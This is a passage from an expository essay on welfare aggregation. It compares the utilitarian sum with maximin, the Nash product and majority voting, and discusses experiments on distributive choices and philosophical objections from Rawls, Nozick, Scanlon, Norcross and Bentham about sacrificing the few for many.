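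Adding the forecast version to the four shared axioms leaves only the sum, and adding the worst-case version leaves only maximin.

Our table illustrates the proof. If the first person gets the second person's utilities, the second gets the third's, and so on, with the fifth getting the first's, repeating the shift gives five versions of the table. Anonymity requires the rule to select the same options in all five. If each version has a one-in-five chance, everyone's expected utility is 8.2 for A, 7.6 for B, 7 for C and 6.6 for D. All five people then prefer A, so by Unanimity the rule must select only A. If the rule had selected B, C or D in the original table, Objective Expected Consistency would require it to select that option here too, so it must have selected A in the original table.

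For maximin, replace the expected utilities with each person's worst case across the five versions. Everyone then has 1 for A, 6 for B, 7 for C and 0 for D, and everyone prefers C. (Majority rule and the Nash product break both conditions, because they pick D and B in the original table and then have to give them up.)

Minimum Consistency seems the less convincing of the two axioms. Its worst-case table shows all five people with a utility of 1 under A, but in each of the five versions only one person has so little, so the condition makes the group respond to a disaster that cannot happen. Objective Expected Consistency describes a situation that the group could be in. An egalitarian can still object, as in the dispute about Harsanyi's theorem, that someone will end up with 1 even though the average is 8.2.

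Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos also recall an older comparison by d'Aspremont and Gevers, who separated the sum from leximin by one axiom on each side. The axiom for leximin, Extreme Equity, applies when a choice affects only two people and one of them will be worse off than the other whatever the group decides. The group must then choose what that person prefers. This is much less attractive than the axiom's name suggests. If one option gives Ann 2 and Ben 90, and the other gives Ann 3 and Ben 4, the group must choose the second.

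### When a majority vote finds the largest total

Groups usually vote, even when they would like to maximise total welfare, because voting is easy and doesn't require knowing anyone's utilities. With only two options, majority preferences cannot form a cycle and nobody has a reason to vote dishonestly, whereas adding up reported utilities invites exaggeration. It therefore matters how often a majority vote picks the option with the larger total.

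Majority rule and the sum agree when the average strength of feeling is the same on both sides. This is the condition from Bentham's argument of 1829, with average gains and losses in place of equal ones. The two rules disagree when the minority's advantage in strength of feeling exceeds the majority's advantage in numbers. In the choice between D and A, three people gain 1 each from D and two people gain an average of 5.5 from A. The majority is one and a half times as large as the minority, but its members care less than a fifth as much.

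The political scientist Douglas Rae considered a committee member who does not know what motions will come up and wants to be on the losing side as rarely as possible. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved Rae's conjecture that simple majority is the best rule for her. The comparison covers rules that pass a motion when a fixed number of members support it, and the proof assumes that members vote independently. In a committee of five whose members are equally likely to vote either way, a member is on the losing side about 31 per cent of the time under majority rule and 47 per cent of the time if motions need unanimous support. In terms of total welfare, counting every defeat as equally bad amounts to assuming equal strength of feeling.

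*Condorcet Meets Bentham* (Pivato 2014) replaces that assumption with a more general one. It compares two options by how much each person gains from having the first instead of the second, counting losses as negative. The sum favours the first option if the mean gain is positive, and majority rule favours it if the median gain is positive. For A against D, the gains are −1, −1, −1, 10 and 1. The median is −1 and the mean is 1.6, so the rules disagree. For A against B, they are 2, 2, 2, 2 and −5, with a median of 2 and a mean of 0.6, so the rules agree. If the mean and the median have the same sign for every pair of options, the option with the largest total is the Condorcet winner. The signs always match when, for every pair, the gap in average welfare is larger than the standard deviation of the individual gains and losses.

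Pivato then asks how likely this is in a large population. He treats voters' utilities as independent draws from a single probability distribution, such as a normal distribution, in which the mean and median differences in utility between any two options have the same sign. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the vote selects the option with the largest total approaches one. In an example with seven options, ten thousand voters and constants chosen for illustration, it is at least 97.5 per cent. He gets similar results when each voter has an ideal policy and likes other policies less the further they are from it, provided that the ideal policies are spread symmetrically enough. In *Statistical utilitarianism*, Pivato (2013) extends the approach to approval voting and other common voting rules, and finds that they too can come close to the largest total in large populations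 of this sort.

These results support majority rule in a large electorate whose members differ in unsystematic ways, but not when a minority has much more at stake than everyone else. Suppose a measure gives 90 per cent of people 1 unit each and takes 20 from each of the others. The median is 1, so the measure wins a majority, but the mean is −1.1, so it lowers total welfare. A larger population makes this mistake more certain, because the share of people who lose 20 settles closer to 10 per cent. Pivato himself observes that winning majority votes and maximising welfare are in general unrelated.

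Voluntary turnout can correct some of this. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* considers large elections in which voting takes some effort, so people who care more are more likely to vote. In the model, majority rule then almost certainly produces the option with the larger total. Suppose an electorate has the same proportions as our five people choosing between D and A, and each unit at stake raises a person's chance of voting by 5 percentage points. The 60 per cent who prefer D gain 1 each, so 3 per cent of the electorate turns out for D. Of those who prefer A, half have 10 at stake and half have 1, so 11 per cent of the electorate turns out for A. The votes divide 3 to 11, as the utilities do. This works only if voting is no harder for people with a lot to lose, but illness or poverty often raises both the stakes and the effort of getting to a polling station.

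Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, compare all the rules that treat members alike and never reward a false report when a group chooses between two options. In many settings majority rule gives members the highest expected utility, as Rae and Taylor's result would suggest. But when members' preferences are correlated, another of these rules can be better for everyone, judged in advance. Pivato reports a result by Yaron Azrieli and Semin Kim that favours weighted votes when some members predictably have more at stake than others. Each member's weight is set by how strong the group expects her preference to be.

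### Which rule people accept

Harsanyi and Rawls each predicted what people would choose if they did not know their own position. The political scientists Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested these predictions by asking small groups to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income before any member knew what share she would get. The options included maximising the average income, which is closest to Harsanyi's prediction, and maximising the minimum income, which is Rawls's. Groups could also choose to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Most groups chose this combination, and Rawls's principle attracted very little support. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, argue that Harsanyi and Rawls went wrong by trying to work out alone what people with different lives would decide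 through discussion. Researchers in Poland repeated the experiments.

In our table, any floor above 1 and no higher than 6 leads to B, as does the Nash product. The groups were distributing money, however, not utility. If falling below a certain income is disastrous, maximising the sum of utilities also gives great weight to keeping people above it. A preference for an income floor is therefore compatible with Harsanyi's view of welfare, even though it contradicts the simple prediction that people would maximise average income.

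Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel showed in 1984 that how people divide goods depends on what the numbers stand for. They asked applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to divide twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados between two people, Jones and Smith, who wanted the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones could extract 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado. Smith could extract 50 from either. Giving Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados yields 1,200 and 600 milligrams, the largest total and also the largest product. Giving Jones eight grapefruit and Smith everything else yields 800 each, which is the maximin division. About four in five respondents chose 800 each. In another version, the same numbers described how much Jones and Smith liked the fruit, measured by what they would pay for it. Fewer than a third then chose the equal division, and more people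 gave Jones every grapefruit. People seem to apply something like maximin to needs, but to be much more willing to maximise the total when only tastes are involved.

Moore and colleagues directly compared the sum and the Nash product. They told participants in the United States that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals would cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or lengthen lives, and participants had to pick the "best compromise". In a typical case, one proposal saves the groups $1, $101 and $101 a visit, and another saves them $51 each. The first has the larger sum, $203 against $153, but the second has a much larger product.

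The four conditions had 102 participants each and differed in which chart, if any, participants saw. In an area chart, the proposal with the largest sum covers the most space, while in a volume chart the proposal with the largest product makes the biggest box. The table shows how many of the 216 answers in each condition followed each rule when the two rules disagreed.

| Chart shown | Nash product | Sum | Third proposal |
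|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 | 26 | 25 |
| Volume | 145 | 38 | 33 |
| Both | 158 | 24 | 34 |
| None | 116 | 37 | 63 |

Random guessing would give each proposal 72 answers. The Nash product did best with the area chart, which should have favoured the sum, so the charts do not seem to have pushed people towards the Nash product. The charts did help people understand the task. When both rules recommended the same proposal, between 64 and 76 per cent of answers agreed with them with charts, but only 42 per cent without. Moore and colleagues also found that people preferred the Nash product to maximin and to a version of the sum with a penalty for inequality.

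This is strong evidence about sums of dollars, minutes and years, but weaker evidence against the sum of utilities. Moore and colleagues note that the Nash product of some quantity ranks options the same way as the sum of its logarithms. A participant who thinks that the hundredth dollar matters less than the first can therefore prefer the equal proposal for utilitarian reasons. If utility is the square root of the dollars saved, for example, savings of 1, 101 and 101 dollars give a total utility of about 21.1, while three savings of 51 dollars give about 21.4. The question also asked for a compromise, which suggests an outcome that all sides could accept, not necessarily the one that does the most good. Moore and colleagues cite earlier experiments, by Justin Bruner among others, in which people preferred the largest total to the highest minimum.

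How often the two rules disagree depends on the outcome values. When Moore and colleagues drew each group's outcome at random from between 1 and 101, the rules disagreed in 17 per cent of cases. When every outcome had to be 1, 51 or 101, they disagreed in fewer than 1 per cent. They also disagreed in fewer than 1 per cent of cases (89 of 12,600) in the Moral Machine data, a collection of people's answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars.

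Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, returned to Rawls's question with a much larger sample. They recruited 2,508 people across five online studies and kept 2,101 after exclusions. Each participant joined a group of four to harvest trees in a computer game, in a position that could be anything from badly disadvantaged to very productive. The other three players were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human. Participants chose whether the group's AI assistant would help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who already had the best positions. Some chose before they knew their own position and others afterwards.

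Not knowing their own position raised participants' odds of choosing to help the worst off by a factor of 9.3 in the first study, though with only 239 people the estimate is very uncertain. The two largest studies, with about 890 people each, gave factors of 2.6 and 2.2. If half of the informed participants had chosen to help the worst off, a factor of 2.6 would mean that 72 per cent of the uninformed did. Part of this effect must come from people in good positions, who had a selfish reason to maximise the total once they knew where they stood. The comparison measures how far self-interest affects the choice of principle, and participants could not choose anything between the two extremes, such as the floor that Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred.

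Harsanyi and Rawls both treated the choice as a decision about risk, but in the first study attitudes to risk explained only 6.5 per cent of the variation in what uninformed participants chose. Whether they mentioned fairness when giving their reasons explained 51 per cent. After the game, Weidinger and colleagues gave everyone a new position and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off now stood to lose by it. Among these, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen without knowing their position kept to their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known. Not knowing did not make people who had chosen the largest total more likely to keep to their choice when they stood to lose by it: 29 per cent of those who had not known their position did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who had.

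In the fifth study, Weidinger and colleagues removed the descriptions of the two principles, called them "Principle A" and "Principle B", and left participants with a bar chart of the results. The effect of not knowing one's position was no longer statistically significant. With only 235 participants, the study may have missed a real effect. Or people may respond more to the words "most disadvantaged" than to unequal numbers. If so, a group's choice between the sum and its rivals will depend partly on how someone describes the options.

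## Large losses to a few outweighed by small gains to many

Policy A has a larger total than policy B only because four people gain from it. If only two of them gained 2 each, the fifth person's loss of 5 would outweigh their gains. Whether a loss is acceptable under the total-welfare criterion therefore depends on how many people gain, and enough small gains can outweigh a loss of any size.

### How large the crowd has to be

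The same algebra that tests Bentham's argument of 1829 gives the size of the crowd. If a measure gives n people a gain of g each and costs k people L each, the sum approves it whenever

n > k × L ÷ g

Under Bentham's criterion, positive gains to enough people outweigh any finite loss, however small each gain is. If one person loses 1,000 units of welfare and others gain 0.001 units each, the total gain exceeds the loss once more than one million people gain. If the loss were a thousand times larger, more than one billion people would have to gain.

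Most of the alternatives to the sum have a threshold too. Suppose everyone starts with a utility of 1,001, so the person who loses 1,000 is left with 1. The Nash product, with everyone's fallback at zero, approves the measure once the crowd passes about 6.9 million. Even the rule with r = 10, which gave the worst-off person enough priority to choose C in our table, approves it once the crowd passes about 10^32, far more people than will ever live. Maximin has no threshold, because no number of gains to others can make up for pushing one person below everyone else.

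Harsanyi thought that such absolute priorities sacrifice too much. In his last reply to Rawls, he argued that societies normally accept finite trade-offs between groups, and that maximin could require redistribution extreme enough to start a civil war. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, who introduce the reply in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, point out that economists have often used maximin to design taxes without getting extreme results, because taxing the rich too heavily discourages them from earning. But they concede that maximin might give more extreme results for other policies.

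### Harm by majorities and harm by minorities

This weakness of the total-welfare criterion differs from the tyranny of the majority. Majority rule would approve the measure above if just two people gained from it, rather than a million. The criterion also rejects some policies that majorities want, such as policy D, and permits some harms that minorities inflict. If 10 people gain 20 each and 90 lose 2 each, total welfare rises by 20, though the measure would lose a vote by 90 to 10.

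Bentham thought that minorities as well as majorities could be oppressors. Rosen (2003), in *Classical Utilitarianism from Hume to Mill*, quotes his comments on the first Greek constitution (1822), which excluded Muslims and Jews from citizenship. Bentham compared them with the Catholics of Ireland, who outnumbered their Protestant rulers, and with Black people in the United States, who were a minority. He thought the oppressors also suffered in all such cases, because they had no security against rebellion. If he was right, oppression often lowers total welfare whichever side is larger. But this argument relies on a claim about how oppressed people behave, and it doesn't apply to a single victim, who can't rebel.

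### Separate lives

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls tries to explain why adding welfare across people seems reasonable. A person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later. The utilitarian applies the same reasoning to a society by imagining an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were her own and satisfies as many as she can, giving more weight to the stronger ones. Rawls objects that this merges many people into one, and that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

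He grants that in a reasonably advanced society, violating the liberty of a few will seldom produce the largest total. He objects that, for a utilitarian, the wrongness of doing so depends on this fact. If the facts were different, a utilitarian would have no reason in principle to deny that "the greater good shared by many" made the violation right.

Nozick (1974) argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that a society is not a single person who can accept a loss for his own greater good. When we go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, the person who suffers is the one who benefits. If we sacrifice one person for the rest of society, we use him for their benefit, and he gets nothing that makes up for his loss.

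Nozick concludes that people's rights are "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. He contrasts this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which would aim to minimise total rights violations. Suppose a mob enraged by a crime is burning and killing its way through a town, and punishing a man known to be innocent would stop it. Minimising violations would require punishing him, but a side constraint forbids it, even though the mob will then violate more rights. Nozick leaves open whether such constraints still hold when the alternative is a catastrophe.

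A contributor to *Reading Nozick* (1981) replies that one can add gains across people without "the silly idea of a social entity". It is enough to believe, as most people do, that it is better for ten people to receive a benefit than for one, worse for ten to suffer a harm than for one, and better for one person to gain a lot than for another to gain a little. This refutes the claim that adding welfare requires imagining society as a giant person. Harsanyi's theorem and the 1977 theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers don't rely on that idea either.

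But the three beliefs do not imply that we should rank outcomes by total welfare, because none of them is about weighing a large loss to one person against small gains to many. If everyone starts at the same level, leximin agrees with all three, yet it still forbids ruining one person to benefit any number of others. So the reply shows that weighing one person's interests against another's makes sense, but not that enough small gains outweigh a large loss.

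The separateness of persons is not enough to reject the sum either. If our group moves from A to B, each of the first four people loses 2 and gets nothing in return, and they are as separate from the fifth person as she is from them. Nozick can avoid this difficulty because his constraints apply to what people do to one another, not to how well off they end up. Those constraints might protect the fifth person if the group starts from B and would have to take something from her by force, and they might protect the other four if it starts from A. To conclude that the group should choose B wherever it starts, we also need to believe that a large loss to one person matters more than small losses to several others, which is what the utilitarian and the critic disagree about.

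### Jones in the transmitter room

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended that belief in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), with an example set in a television station. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match will last another hour, and his injury will not get worse if the station waits. Scanlon thought the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

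If the hour of shocks lowers Jones's welfare by 1,000 units and the interruption lowers each viewer's by 0.001, leaving him there gives the higher total once the audience passes one million. World Cup matches have much larger audiences than that. A utilitarian can object that these numbers understate his agony, but assigning him a larger loss only raises the audience needed.

Scanlon reached his verdict by comparing individuals' objections one at a time. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing part of a match. No viewer may add other viewers' disappointment to her own. On this view an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, and Jones could reasonably reject a principle that allowed others to leave him where he was.

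This kind of reasoning has trouble when the losses on both sides are equally large. Zhang (2024) observes in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that a person-by-person approach deals well with a life against headaches but does not readily explain why we should save the larger of two groups whose lives are at stake. If one person is drowning on one side of a lake and five on the other, each of the six has the same complaint about being left to die. Scanlon proposed that one person on each side balances the other and the remaining four break the tie. Zhang reports that this argument has not persuaded critics.

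Our table gives a simple version of both steps. Choosing A instead of B costs the fifth person 5, while choosing B instead of A costs nobody more than 2, so B is better. Between B and C, the largest loss on either side is 1. The fifth person would lose 1 under B, and four people would lose 1 each under C. If the number of people breaks the tie, the group chooses B. (Scanlon did not reduce every complaint to a difference in utility, so this is only part of his theory.)

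Some philosophers have looked for a compromise in which numbers count only when the harms are of comparable seriousness. Under such a rule, a million broken legs can outweigh one person's two broken legs, but no number of headaches can outweigh a death. This matches many people's judgements better than either always adding up harms or never doing so. But the rule needs a line between comparable and incomparable harms, even though harms vary in seriousness by small degrees.

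### What diminishing marginal utility protects

Utilitarians can often show that the cases critics fear would not raise total welfare. Their most familiar argument relies on diminishing marginal utility, which means that an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many. Suppose a government takes £9,900 from a person with £10,000 and gives £1 each to 9,900 people who each have £40,000. If utility is the square root of income, the poor person's utility falls from 100 to 10. The others gain about 0.0025 each, or 24.75 altogether, so the total falls by about 65.

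If everyone gets the same utility from the same income, diminishing marginal utility means that moving a pound from a poorer person to a richer one takes away more utility than it adds. This holds however many richer people share the money, because a fixed amount gives each of them less as their number grows. The total-welfare criterion therefore rejects simple transfers of money from poor to rich, as its critics want.

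It gives them much less elsewhere. Viewers don't have to divide a broadcast between them, so the audience can grow by a million without reducing each person's gain. The same is true of a motorway that destroys one family's home and shortens everybody else's journey. And because g and L measure utility, they already include any effect of diminishing marginal utility, which can't be invoked again to reverse the result once n × g exceeds k × L.

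The argument also disadvantages people who get little benefit from resources. Suppose two people must share £100. One gets a utility of √x from an income of x, and the other, because of a disability, gets half as much utility from any given income. Their total utility is √x + ½ × √(100 − x), which is largest when x is 80. The disabled person then gets £20 and a utility of about 2.2, while the other person gets £80 and a utility of about 8.9. An equal split would have given them about 3.5 and 7.1. Sen made this objection in the early 1970s. The person who is worse off at every level of income receives less income, and the poor person in the earlier example keeps hers, because each pound goes to whoever gains most from it.

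### The innocent man and the cost of fear

The philosopher H. J. McCloskey argued in the 1960s that utilitarians must punish innocent people whenever doing so is useful, because they don't consider whether punishment is deserved. Philosophers usually discuss this using the example of a sheriff who can prevent a deadly riot by framing and executing an innocent man. J. J. C. Smart, an Australian utilitarian, accepted that the sheriff might be justified.

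This example differs from the transmitter room because the riot would kill people, so the losses on both sides are large. Someone who believes we should save five lives rather than one can still think the sheriff wrongs the man he hangs. The case tests whether people have rights that hold even when violating them would increase total welfare, whether the individual gains are large or small.

Rosen thinks McCloskey was attacking something other than classical utilitarianism. He traces the charge to British philosophers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, who reduced Bentham's theory of punishment to deterrence. Bentham also had what Rosen calls secondary principles, rules that legislators justify by their contribution to happiness and then use to judge particular practices. One requires punishment to be in proportion to the harm an offence has done, so an act that has done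 no harm is not a crime and warrants no punishment.

That is a fair account of how Bentham wanted courts to work, but it doesn't resolve the sheriff's case. The sheriff knows that the man has committed no crime and wants to kill him anyway. We could reply that this isn't punishment, which is the kind of reply the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called a "definitional stop", but we would still have to say whether the killing is wrong.

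Rosen also gives a more substantial answer on Bentham's behalf, based on security. People can make plans only if they can rely on keeping their lives, liberty and property, and Bentham ranked this security above every other ingredient of happiness that a law can provide. Rosen argues that if a sheriff can hang an innocent man, he can hang anyone, and the fear this would cause everyone else would far outweigh whatever the execution achieves.

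To see how much work fear can do, return to the crowd of n people who gain g each, and suppose that each of them also loses f through fear of being the next victim. The total now changes by

n × (g − f) − k × L

If each person's fear, f, is larger than each person's gain, g, no crowd is large enough to outweigh the loss. Adding people makes the total worse, because each of them loses more to fear than they gain. This defence is stronger than critics usually allow. If f is smaller than g, the fear raises the number of people needed to outweigh the loss. With g at 0.001 and f at 0.0005, outweighing one person's loss of 1,000 takes more than two million people, instead of the one million it would take without the fear.

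If the authorities pick k victims at random from a large population of about n people, each person's chance of being picked is about k ÷ n, and their expected loss is about k × L ÷ n. If each person's fear matches their expected loss, the total fear is about k × L, the same as the victims' own loss. Fear in proportion to the danger therefore only doubles the threshold. For Bentham's reply to rule out the sacrifice altogether, people have to be more frightened than the risk justifies. They often are, but a defence of the innocent that relies on exaggerated fear could fail if people became calmer.

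The fear can also be missing. If the sheriff keeps his secret, the execution frightens nobody. In the transmitter room case, viewers have little reason to expect that a transmitter will fall on them. When everyone knows that the victims will come from one group, people outside it have no reason to worry.

### Bentham and slavery

Slavery is the hardest case for an appeal to security, because free people can be confident that it will never happen to them. Bentham discussed it in an article he drafted for the *Westminster Review*, around the time he was dropping "the greatest number" from his slogan. His example, which Rosen quotes, is a community of 4,001 people with equal happiness, wealth and liberty. We then enslave 2,000 of them and divide them and their property among the other 2,001. Bentham asked whether this would increase the happiness of the whole, and wrote that "The question answers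 itself". His reason was that a person has a greater capacity for unhappiness than for happiness in any given time.

With these numbers he is surely right, but he again chose two groups of almost equal size. If 4,000 citizens jointly owned one slave, her loss would have to be more than 4,000 times as large as each citizen's gain for total welfare to fall. Perhaps it would be, since one slave's work would do little for each of 4,000 people. If she had a rare skill that could benefit all of them at once, the answer would be less certain.

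In his writings on the civil code, Bentham said that if every master had only one slave, he might hesitate to judge whether slavery's disadvantages outweighed its advantages. He condemned it because in practice one master owned hundreds of slaves, so many people suffered for the benefit of one. This was a good argument against the plantations of his time, but as a reason for thinking slavery wrong, it has the odd implication that the case against a slave-owner is weaker if he owns fewer slaves and shares them with more people.

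Security also protects the wrong people. Rosen writes that Bentham and Mill considered disappointing a settled expectation, as when a citizen suddenly becomes a slave, so fundamental an injustice that no increase in happiness elsewhere could justify it. This protects people who are already free, but someone born into slavery may never have expected freedom, while her owner expects to keep her. Bentham wanted to end slavery, but he favoured doing it gradually, partly out of regard for the owners' expectations.

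Bentham made a similar adjustment in his advice to the Greeks. He hoped they would eventually give Muslims equal rights. In the meantime, he suggested raising the voting age for non-Greeks if they outnumbered Greeks in too many districts, and letting Turks keep swords and pistols while only Greeks trained with muskets. These proposals were humane compared with permanent exclusion and complete disarmament, but they made one group's rights depend on how much another group feared it. An appeal to security can therefore restrict people's rights as well as protect them.

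Two scholars have argued that Bentham's theory gives individuals firmer protection than this. Paul Kelly, in *Utilitarianism and Distributive Justice* (1990), held that Bentham wanted legislators to guarantee each person a secure area of life in which to pursue happiness in his or her own way, and to leave the rest to individuals, rather than pursue the largest total directly. Rosen goes further and argues that when Bentham, who coined the word "maximize", told governments to maximize happiness, he meant that they should extend it to as many people and as equally as possible. Rosen cites verses Bentham wrote to help readers remember his method, which say of pleasures, "If it be public, wide let them extend".

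The last line of the same verses says that if pains must come, "let them extend to few". The transmitter room meets that instruction, since only Jones is in pain. A concern with how many people share in happiness can therefore support sacrificing one person as easily as it can forbid it. Equality of outcome would do better, and Rosen thinks that Bentham was committed to it wherever it was achievable. If Rosen is right, Bentham can answer the critics, but only because he was not simply applying the sum. Gustafsson's reading, on which Bentham accepted unequal results for the sake of a larger total, fits his instructions to legislators better. Kelly's version raises a similar question, which is whether legislators may remove a person's secure area whenever doing so would raise the total. If they may not, they have added a floor to the sum. If they may, the slave's protection again depends on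 the numbers.

### Choosing rules instead of acts

Harsanyi accepted that a society would do badly if its members broke promises and violated rights whenever they expected a small increase in the total. From 1977 onwards he defended rule utilitarianism, which applies the sum to rules instead of individual acts. Under this theory, people should follow the moral code that would produce the most welfare if everyone followed it, even when breaking it would do slightly more good on a particular occasion. People who can rely on their rights plan, save and cooperate in ways they otherwise would not. Fleurbaey and colleagues note that although Harsanyi rejected absolute priorities in general, he allowed moral duties to take absolute precedence over other interests.

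Suppose that sheriffs in ten towns each believe that framing an innocent man will raise total welfare by 20. Four are right. The other six misjudge the danger or fail to keep the secret, and each lowers welfare by 30. A rule that lets sheriffs use their own judgement changes the total by 4 × 20 − 6 × 30 = −100, while a rule that forbids framing leaves it unchanged. The second rule is better, and it forbids even the four sheriffs who are right from framing anyone.

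This is a good reason not to trust officials with such decisions, even when a particular execution would remain secret. It does not apply when the facts are plain and the rule is easy to follow. A television company could adopt a rule against interrupting a broadcast to more than ten million viewers to spare one person an hour of pain, if waiting will do no lasting damage. With the earlier numbers and an audience of ten million, following the rule would raise the total by 10,000,000 × 0.001 − 1,000 = 9,000 each time. Accidents of this kind are so rare that the rule would cause almost no fear, and the company is unlikely to misjudge the size of its audience by enough to matter. Rule utilitarianism therefore implies that the company should leave Jones where he is, for the same reason that the sum does.

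The rule utilitarian could reply that people who followed such a rule would become callous in other situations, and that a general habit of rescuing people in agony does more good. That may be true, but it depends on a further fact about human psychology, and Rawls had already allowed that such facts usually favour justice. He said that relying on them treats our convictions about justice as "a socially useful illusion". Smart's objection to rule utilitarianism was that following a rule is "rule worship" if we are certain that breaking it would do more good. A utilitarian who makes an exception for every such case is again judging acts one by one, and one who refuses has to explain why a rule justified only by its contribution to welfare should take priority over welfare.

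### Accepting the conclusion

In *Comparing Harms* (1997), the philosopher Alastair Norcross defends the claim that we may kill an innocent person to prevent a large enough finite number of mild headaches. He doesn't try to show that such cases are rare. If he is right, critics are correct that summing welfare has this consequence but wrong to treat it as a fault.

He begins with a chain of comparisons. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but enough headaches are worse than one sprain. Enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and so on through more serious injuries, until enough mutilations are worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive, so that x is worse than z whenever x is worse than y and y is worse than z, then enough headaches are worse than one death. To reject the last comparison, someone would have to say that one death is worse than the severe mutilation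 of every sentient being in the universe. If they give up transitivity instead, they can face a choice between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches in which every option is worse than some other.

The argument has a gap when stated generally, because the chain might never reach death even if enough instances of each harm always outweigh one instance of a slightly worse harm. (The series 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on keeps rising but never reaches 2.) The gap matters less for Norcross's own chain, which has only a few links. A critic has to say which link fails and explain why no number of the injuries just below it can outweigh a single injury just above it. The compromise between Scanlon's view and the sum faces the same difficulty.

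Norcross's other argument concerns speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives every year, and its main drawback would be slower journeys. Few people think the country is obliged to adopt one, so most people accept some deaths for the sake of many small conveniences. Norcross considers eight differences between this case and killing someone to prevent headaches, and argues that none of them justifies accepting one and rejecting the other.

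- **Nobody knows who the road victims will be.** He imagines a governor who wants to kill the few survivors of a disaster in New York. Dropping a hydrogen bomb on the city, so that nobody can ever identify the dead, is no better than first recording their names.
- **Drivers benefit from the system and accept the risk.** Many victims are children or pedestrians, and some die from the extra air pollution without ever going near a car.
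- **A government that allows fast driving does not kill anyone or intend any deaths.** For this to settle the matter, intentionally killing one person would have to be worse than letting any number die. But if shooting one man is the only way to stop a bomb that will kill everyone on Earth, including him, it can't be worse to shoot.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, makes a similar argument with numbers. One death is better than a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of five million people, since that risk can be expected to kill five of them. That risk for each of them is better than a moderate headache for each of them lasting a day. By transitivity, one death is better than the five million headaches.

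The second step is plausible because people take such risks themselves, for example by driving to a chemist for painkillers. In the earlier notation, a person who accepts a probability p of losing L in return for a gain of g judges that g > p × L. Multiplying both sides by n gives n × g > n × p × L, which is the condition under which the total-welfare criterion favours the risk. When g is 0.001 and L is 1,000, the two sides are equal at a risk of one in a million, so the crowd in the first example had to exceed one million. Someone who believes that death is infinitely bad can reject the calculation, but could then never justify driving to the chemist.

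The two situations still differ in a way that matters to Rawls and Nozick. When five million people each take a small risk to avoid their own headaches, each person's expected gain makes up for that person's risk. About five of them will probably die, but nobody is sacrificed for anyone else when they decide. Jones, however, gets nothing from the viewers' enjoyment. Norcross replies that killing someone to cure headaches seems no better if the victim had a headache too. But that victim already knows she will die, so curing her headache does not compensate her. The test is whether the arrangement was a reasonable gamble for her before anyone knew who would lose.

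Suppose a faster road would cause the same number of deaths as before, but all in one village whose residents never use the road. The total-welfare criterion ranks the two roads equally. Many people who accept the present speed limit would object to the second road, and they could do so without claiming that a life outweighs any amount of inconvenience. Norcross's example of pollution victims shows that real policies already cause some deaths like those in the village, but that may be a reason to worry about those policies rather than to accept the road. His arguments make it very hard to hold that small benefits can never outweigh a death. They do not show that the number of beneficiaries needed to justify a death is the same whether everyone shares the risk or one person bears all of it.

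## Strong convictions and preferences about other people's lives

Suppose that 100 of a town's 1,000 residents prize a religious rite that they hold in their own homes. The other 900 mildly disapprove of it, although it affects them in no other way. If the town allows the rite, each of the 100 gains 8 units of utility and each of the 900 loses 1. (Utility here measures how strongly a resident prefers one outcome to the other, whatever the reason.) The total changes by

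100 × 8 − 900 × 1 = −100

so the total-welfare criterion tells the town to ban the rite. If the town leaves out the disapproval, the total rises by 800 and the rite goes ahead. Nothing in the formula for W settles which calculation is right.

The viewers in Scanlon's example would have missed part of a match, a loss in their own lives, whereas the 900 lose only the outcome they want for their neighbours. Preferences like those of the 900 matter most when a group adds up values instead of incomes or pleasures, because someone who values piety or personal freedom usually has a view about how other people should live.

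Bernard Williams gave a harsher example, quoted in Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000). A prejudiced majority finds even the knowledge that a minority is present "very disagreeable", and if the minority is small enough, removing it may raise total welfare. Sen compares two societies with identical utilities. In one, the government has taken money from a rich person and given it to a poorer one. In the other, it has let the second person torture the first for pleasure. A rule based only on utilities must rank the two societies equally.

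Richard Hare called such examples "fantastic cases" and said that no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh their suffering. But Harsanyi conceded that even without such intensity, a high enough ratio of Nazis to Jews would mean that the largest total required murder. Chang adds that intolerance can also tip a close decision about immigration or the treatment of homosexuals, which needs no strange assumptions. There is also experimental evidence of malice. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences*, a short essay on behavioural research, describes money-burning games in which people are willing to make others worse off at a cost to themselves.

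### Dworkin's charge of double counting

In 1977 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed that utilitarians should count only some preferences. He distinguished personal preferences, which concern one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which concern the goods and opportunities other people receive. A white applicant may favour a law school that excludes Black students because the exclusion improves his own chances (a personal preference) or because he despises them (an external one), and he may well have both preferences.

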